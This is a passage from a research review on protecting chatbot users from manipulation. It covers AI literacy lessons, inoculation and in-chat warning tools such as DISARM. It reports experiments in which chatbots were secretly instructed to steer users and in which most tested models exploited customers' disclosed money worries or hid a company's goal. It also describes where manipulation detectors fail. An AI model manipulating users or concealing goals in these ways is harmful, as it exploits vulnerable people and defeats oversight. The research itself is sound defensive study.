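The closest test with chatbots is Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which had not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments, some participants read a short warning before talking to a chatbot, while a control group did not. The warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

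In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed both chatbots to change the participant's mind, usually by arguing against the participant's starting position. Participants rated their views immediately before and after the conversation, and those in the housing experiment also chose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation.

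Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Measured in points, the reduction looks closer to a quarter, because people without a warning changed by about 8 points on average on a 100-point scale and the warnings reduced that by about 2 points. The two calculations can differ because averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points. The 8-point figure is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 16 points. The warnings did have an effect, but 48% is a rough estimate of its size.

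A third group in the political experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This extra detail made no detectable difference: the fuller warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2. Participants may not have needed the detail, since a chatbot's aim is obvious when it argues for a higher minimum wage over several exchanges. The aim is much less obvious when a shop's chatbot appears to be comparing two pairs of headphones impartially, and knowing which pair the shop wants to sell might then help a great deal.

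Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether warned people would also discount an honest adviser. Participants' trust in generative AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least somewhat targeted. But people could keep the same opinion of AI in general and still be needlessly wary of the next chatbot they talk to.

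Needless wariness could do more harm than manipulation if most chatbots are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten chatbots move a user's beliefs 8 points closer to the truth and the tenth moves them 8 points further away. The user gains 6.4 points per chat on average. A warning that halved every chatbot's influence would reduce that gain to 3.2 points, while one that halved only the manipulative chatbots' influence would raise it only to 6.8.

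The experiments also don't show whether socially skilled people benefit more from a warning. It might help them more by prompting them to use a skill they don't normally apply to machines, or less if they were already wondering about the chatbot's motives.

### Learning the tactics in advance

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines (*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, 2026). An inoculation lesson exposes people to a weak attempt at persuasion so that they have an answer ready for a stronger one, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it builds defences against the real one.

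A lesson for headphone customers could start with a warning that a shop's chatbot may try to steer them. It could then show them a weak attempt, such as "People with a good ear always choose the blue pair", and explain that a compliment to the customer reveals nothing about the headphones. Customers who have practiced this rebuttal may be quicker to use it when a chatbot flatters them more subtly.

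A chatbot can keep varying its arguments, so inoculation is more useful if it also protects people against ones the lesson didn't cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found it does. The paper proposes building inoculation into lessons about AI, which is reasonable, but most of the evidence for this concerns other kinds of persuasion, such as misleading news and videos.

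Psychologists have argued about whether inoculation improves people's judgement of news or just makes them more suspicious, a dispute Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that inoculation made people more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false, and a second study with new data found the same. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, and found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

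The newer analysis deserves more weight because it covers much more data, though Stafford points out that the 33 experiments came from proponents of inoculation. Even if its conclusion about news is correct, manipulative chatbots could be harder to spot because a chatbot, unlike a headline, can drop a tactic that isn't working and try another.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons about manipulative tactics with a live chatbot. The 150 American participants were in five groups of 30. Two groups received warnings during the conversation instead of a lesson. A third had no preparation, a fourth read a briefing that defined five manipulative patterns, including flattery and favouring a brand, and the fifth read the same briefing and also wrote an example of a manipulative message.

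Everyone then used a chatbot built on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted it to use the five patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative. They also made choices during the tasks, such as between two hotels.

| | No briefing | Briefing | Briefing and writing exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies flagged | 3.7% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
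| Steered choices that went the chatbot's way | 71.7% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

Neither briefed group differed significantly from the unprepared group on either measure. All three groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been. However, groups of 30 are too small to reveal a moderate effect. Pooling the two briefed groups gives a fall of about 12 percentage points in steered choices, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The briefing probably made people somewhat less compliant, although combining groups after seeing the results can make a finding look more certain than it is.

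The briefing may have made participants wary of all suggestions. The flagging rate can't rule this out because it covers only the manipulative replies. Counting how often participants flagged the 18 ordinary replies could rule it out.

Across all five groups, participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies and followed 77% of the suggestions in them. One hotel the chatbot promoted cost more than its rival and had lower ratings, but a suggestion that comes after a compliment can be good, so following one was not always a mistake.

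### Learning how chatbots work

AI literacy lessons teach people how AI systems work and where they go wrong. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested one, a 15-minute game. The player acts as a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the response that will earn the higher reward. The game also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade.

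The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. In the same session, each participant talked with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third recommended hotels and prioritized some as "featured". Participants knew they wouldn't really have to pay.

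Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted, which is a smaller effect than 42% fewer people giving in. For example, 32% of those who had watched the video paid the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, and cutting the odds by 42% would lower that to about 22%. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

One chatbot was raising money for a real charity, so the experiment gives some indication of whether the lesson made people more discerning. Players were less likely to comply with each of the three chatbots, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. They also see some signs of discernment, because among participants who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than video watchers did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to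 the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But only about 15 of the video watchers paid the chatbot without a cause, and probably fewer of the players, so a few generous people could have produced the difference in those payments.

It's also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than video watchers did, but people with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded. Playing the model lets people practice taking its perspective, but it may be more useful to take the perspective of whoever instructs it. A customer who understands how a chatbot learned to write pleasing answers may still not think about the shop that wrote its instructions.

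### How long the protection lasts

All four chatbot experiments tested people in the same session as the training. The lesson was still fresh, and some participants may have resisted because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. Outside the laboratory, users could go months after a lesson before a chatbot tries to exploit them.

Earlier research on inoculation suggests that resistance starts to fade after about two weeks. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments that followed 11,759 Americans after they read a text, played a game or received another kind of inoculation. Refreshing people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer. If lessons about chatbots fade in the same way, a single workshop of the kind Işık and Goswami recommend would need regular refreshers.

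## Can warnings and explanations in the chat make up for missed signs?

In the most promising test so far, labels that identified a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation removed most of its influence on users. But those labels came from the chatbot's own plan. A real warning system would have to detect the tactics from the text of the conversation, and software that does this makes many more mistakes.

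Unlike a lesson, a warning in the chat doesn't rely on the user's memory. It could also help people who are bad at working out motives, because it points out the motive.

### How DISARM works

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation in a chat window. Suppose the headphone shop's chatbot ran inside it. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice would appear in the middle of the customer's screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Labels would also appear on earlier replies, so she could see that the manipulation began while the chat still felt ordinary.

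After a short tutorial, the interface mostly shows just a small tag under each manipulative reply, naming the kind of pressure. If the customer clicks on a reply, DISARM highlights the manipulative phrase, such as "People with a good ear always choose the blue pair". It names the tactic (here, flattery), explains how it might work on her and describes the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary modelled on food labels lists the tactics used so far, the share of replies that used one, and what a better assistant would have done. She can open the summary at any time, and it appears in full when the conversation ends.

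Smith and colleagues chose this design after watching 12 people use an earlier version. The participants rarely opened a detailed panel beside the chat but found the tags useful. One had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A tag may help a user like this explain their unease.

### What it did to people's beliefs

The main experiment's analysis covered 488 Americans who asked an AI agent for advice. The researchers randomly gave 238 of them DISARM and the other 250 an ordinary chat window. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, sent the agent seven to ten messages and rated the statement again. Those who asked about productivity, for example, rated the claim that overworking can lead to better outcomes. In both groups, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer participants toward a harmful goal.

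People using the ordinary chat window moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's goal, compared with 3.3 points for people using DISARM. That 12-point difference is a 78% reduction, or half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Individual shifts varied widely, and if they followed a bell curve, about three in ten DISARM users still moved at least 15 points.

The 12-point difference is more trustworthy than the 78%. The software offered participants topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again, whatever happens in between. If this accounted for three points of the rise in each group, the difference would still be 12 points, but DISARM would have removed 98% of the agent's influence. Some of the statements were also reasonable, such as the claim that AI can help with decision making, so agreeing with them more wasn't always a mistake.

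DISARM also changed what people thought of the agent. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, before the researchers revealed the hidden goal.

| Rating | Ordinary window | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The agent is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| The agent is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
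| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Participants lowered their opinion of the agent's ethics more than their opinion of its competence. They also became less willing to act on the advice, but their willingness changed less than their view of the agent's intentions.

Telling people about the hidden goal afterwards seemed to do less. When the researchers revealed it to those with the ordinary window, their willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 among DISARM users before the researchers told them.

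### How people answered back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users by how the user responded to the agent. A few messages fell into more than one category.

| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Went along or gave a short answer | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Tried to redirect the agent | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" |
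| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenged the agent's motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

Users questioned the agent's claims about six times as often as its motives, even though DISARM had told them about the motives. They may have seen little point in asking a manipulative agent about its motives.

Smith and colleagues conclude that awareness did not always lead to active resistance, but their figures are hard to interpret because they include messages that people sent before the notice appeared. Users sent about eight messages each, so between a quarter and three-eighths of the total came too early for DISARM to affect them. On the other hand, nearly half of the messages in the redirecting category just asked for more specific advice, as an eager customer might ("Can you name like specific stocks or etfs"). The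 researchers also didn't sort the messages of people with the ordinary window, so we can't tell from the counts whether DISARM made people push back more.

Users who went along with the agent more often moved further toward its goal (a correlation of 0.28), while those who expressed doubt or unease moved less (−0.22). Expressing doubt or unease may have protected users, or users who already disagreed may have expressed it more.

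### Why the result may not carry over

The experiment gave DISARM ideal conditions. Before each reply, the agent chose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. But a shop that wanted to manipulate its customers wouldn't give DISARM access to its chatbot's plans.

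The agent also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. If DISARM encouraged people to object, the agent may have backed off more often, which would explain part of the smaller belief shift. A real manipulator might change tactics and continue instead.

DISARM users saw the full summary just before they rated their belief again. As in the training experiments, the protection may therefore have been short-lived, or users may have chosen their ratings partly to please the researchers.

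Both groups met a manipulative agent, so the researchers didn't test whether DISARM users would still trust an honest one. DISARM users did show one small sign of wider distrust. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, these users believed less strongly than before the study that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart (4.18, down from 4.61), while the other group's rating hardly changed (4.54, down from 4.60). But on the other three general questions, both groups lost similar amounts of trust in AI.

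Smith and colleagues asked participants about their education, use of AI and trust in other people, but they don't report a measure of social skill, so it is unknown whether less skilled users gain most from the tags. They might, because they miss more signs, or skilled users might gain more because they know how to respond to the agent's flattery once a tag marks it.

Even if this experiment had included a skill test, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference in effect between more and less skilled participants. DISARM reduced belief shift by about 12 points on average, with a standard error of about 2.1. If the researchers had split participants into a more skilled and a less skilled half, the difference between the two effects would have had a standard error of about 4.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, they would have needed a true one of about 12 points,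 such as a reduction of 18 points in one half and 6 in the other.

### Simpler warnings

DISARM combined a notice, tags, explanations and a summary, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. Experiments with simpler warnings suggest that what the user learns from a warning matters.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label for this purpose with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group knew it was an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

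A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. They moved only 6.3 points. A notice about the chatbot's purpose can therefore halve its influence without any tags or highlighted phrases, and the notice in DISARM may also have caused much of the effect there. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the people who resisted may have dismissed good arguments.

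Telling users about a problem doesn't always protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a label saying the AI was sycophantic. The label slightly reduced their trust in the AI but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), based on two experiments with 2,012 people, concludes that labels modelled on those in online shops don't seem to make an AI's persuasion clear to shoppers.

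General labels may fail because users can't connect them to a particular piece of advice. Adam can't tell from the label "This AI may be sycophantic" which sentence about Nina to doubt. Users may also discount a seller's claims more readily than praise they want to believe. Nobody has compared these two explanations directly.

The timing of warnings and the effort they require may also matter. In the trip-planning experiment described earlier, Poonsiriwong and colleagues warned one group whenever their monitoring software detected manipulation. People in this group followed 53.7% of the chatbot's steered suggestions, while people who got no help followed 71.7%. A third group, who had to write a response to each warning, followed 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups. The extra effort showed no clear benefit, though the groups were small.

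The warnings barely affected how often people themselves reported manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. A warning may therefore help people make a better choice without making them better at noticing manipulation. If so, they would lose that protection when they stopped using the software.

### Can software find manipulation in the text?

Unlike DISARM, Poonsiriwong and colleagues' software worked from the conversation itself, so a monitor can change what people do without access to the chatbot's plan. But the researchers had scripted manipulation into more than a third of the replies, probably far more than most users encounter.

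Smith and colleagues also tried to label manipulation from text alone, but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same ones. They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The κ between the model and the humans was between 0.010 and 0.106. If there were only two equally common labels, a κ of 0.106 would mean agreeing on 55% of replies, compared with 50% by chance.

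The humans agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486, or roughly 68% to 74% in the same example), so although the classifier may have been poor, it also had no clear standard to meet. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation.

A narrower definition of manipulation gives better results. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for one kind, in which a company's chatbot uses a weakness that the customer has disclosed. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A chatbot with no sales goal recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

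The researchers repeated this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. They found out which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other one for the company. They also varied one sentence of the customer's message, from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now". Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the company's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it.

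Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies and trained small language models to distinguish exploitative sales talk from other sales talk. In tests with equal numbers of each, these detectors were right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message included. General-purpose AI models without this training were right at most 62% of the time.

| | DISARM | Detectors by Jiang and colleagues |
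|---|---|---|
| Source of information | The agent's own plan | The reply, with or without the customer's message |
| Target | 17 tactics and 5 hidden incentives | Use of a disclosed weakness to push an option |
| Setting | Live chats with real users | Single replies to invented customers |
| Non-manipulative replies for comparison | None from an honest agent | Many |
| Effect on users | Measured | Not measured |

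The detectors were tested on easier material than a real monitor would handle. Two AI judges labelled the replies, and the researchers left out any the judges disagreed on. Each customer also had only two options and received one reply.

The customer's message matters because the same sentence can be harmless to one person and exploitative to another. An offer to spread the cost over 12 months is ordinary information for a rich customer, but it could put pressure on someone who has just said they can't pay their bills. Jiang and colleagues tested cases where swapping the customer's disclosure changed the correct label. A detector that read only the reply was right half the time, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

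The detectors worked worst for the customers who most needed protection. On replies from the openly available models, the better detector missed 29% of exploitative sales talk aimed at customers who said money was tight, but 10% when customers said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies to a worried customer use much the same words. When the customer's weakness was missing from the training examples, the detector's AUC (the chance that it scores a random exploitative reply higher than a random ordinary one) fell from 84% to 73%. Guessing would give 50%.

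Telling whether a company had ordered the sales talk was harder still, because chatbots sometimes push an option without being told to. When the company told its chatbot to hide the goal, the AUC for this task fell to between 53% and 61%. Two people who tried the task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the detector's AUC to 84% on models it hadn't seen before, but an auditor won't always have examples of the method a company uses.

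### Will users believe an accurate warning?

An accurate lie detector protects users only if they act on its verdicts. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 373 people who read ten short accounts, some deceptive, of events such as car accidents. Each account appeared with a verdict and confidence level from a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers told some participants that the detector was right 89% of the time and others 54%, and chose its verdicts to match those rates.

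People with the accurate detector reached an AUC of 0.76, but the detector alone reached 0.90, so they would have done better to copy it. The detector probably still helped them, since people with the inaccurate one reached only 0.57, but the experiment had no comparison group that worked without a detector.

Participants mostly resisted the detector's accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved its verdicts of deception an average of 19 points toward honesty, but moved its verdicts of honesty only 5 points toward deception. The more confident the accusation, the further their ratings were from it, partly because someone who always gives moderate ratings will be furthest from the most extreme verdicts. Caution alone can't explain the lower AUC, though, because a person who halved the detector's confidence every time would still rank the accounts in the same order and have the same AUC.

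Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts, so some of them may have overrated their own skill. People also tend to assume honesty and may not want to accuse someone unfairly. The first explanation is worrying for chat warnings, because a user who thinks they are good at reading people could ignore a correct one. The second may matter less with a shop's chatbot, since accusing it doesn't hurt anyone's feelings, but a user who depends on a companion chatbot might find the accusation much harder to accept.

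DISARM could be more convincing than this lie detector. Its notice warned that the chatbot *could* be manipulative, and users could see the suspicious phrase and an explanation, while Loconte and colleagues' participants saw only a verdict and a confidence level. An experiment that includes false warnings could test whether explanations would also persuade people to accept them.

### What a usable warning would need

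An accurate detector can still produce too many false alarms when manipulation is rare. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 9.1% of the replies were exploitative. Their best detector caught 67% of these, and about 65% of its alarms were right, which means it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If only 1% of replies were exploitative, only about 16% of its alarms would be right. At the same 3.6% error rate, an honest conversation with eight replies would have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

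Jiang and colleagues suggest flagging replies more readily when a customer mentions distress or money worries, because the detector misses more in those conversations. Those customers would also get more false alarms, and might start to ignore the real ones.

The warning must also be independent of the company that runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on what the company reports, so they recommend that such notices be binding and auditable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' sales goals. A company could break either rule, but an inspector would have a notice or a registered goal to check.

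An outside monitor, such as a browser extension, can work without the company's cooperation, but it has to read the conversation, including anything the user has disclosed about their health or debts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model for their monitor partly so it could eventually run on the user's own device.

A monitor that reads only the text should also limit its claims to what the text shows. DISARM could identify the agent's hidden incentive because it had access to the agent's plan. For an outside monitor, it is safer to warn, "This reply uses your money worries as a reason to buy", than to say that the shop ordered the tactic, because the customer can check the warning against the reply.

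Even a careful monitor could give false reassurance. It can't highlight information that the AI leaves out, so a customer who sees no tags may assume the advice is sound. Tags can also reassure people by suggesting that it is safe to keep talking as long as the chat is monitored. Smith and colleagues raise this danger and say that the safest response may sometimes be to switch to another adviser or stop using the system. Their experiment couldn't show how many people would do either, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.
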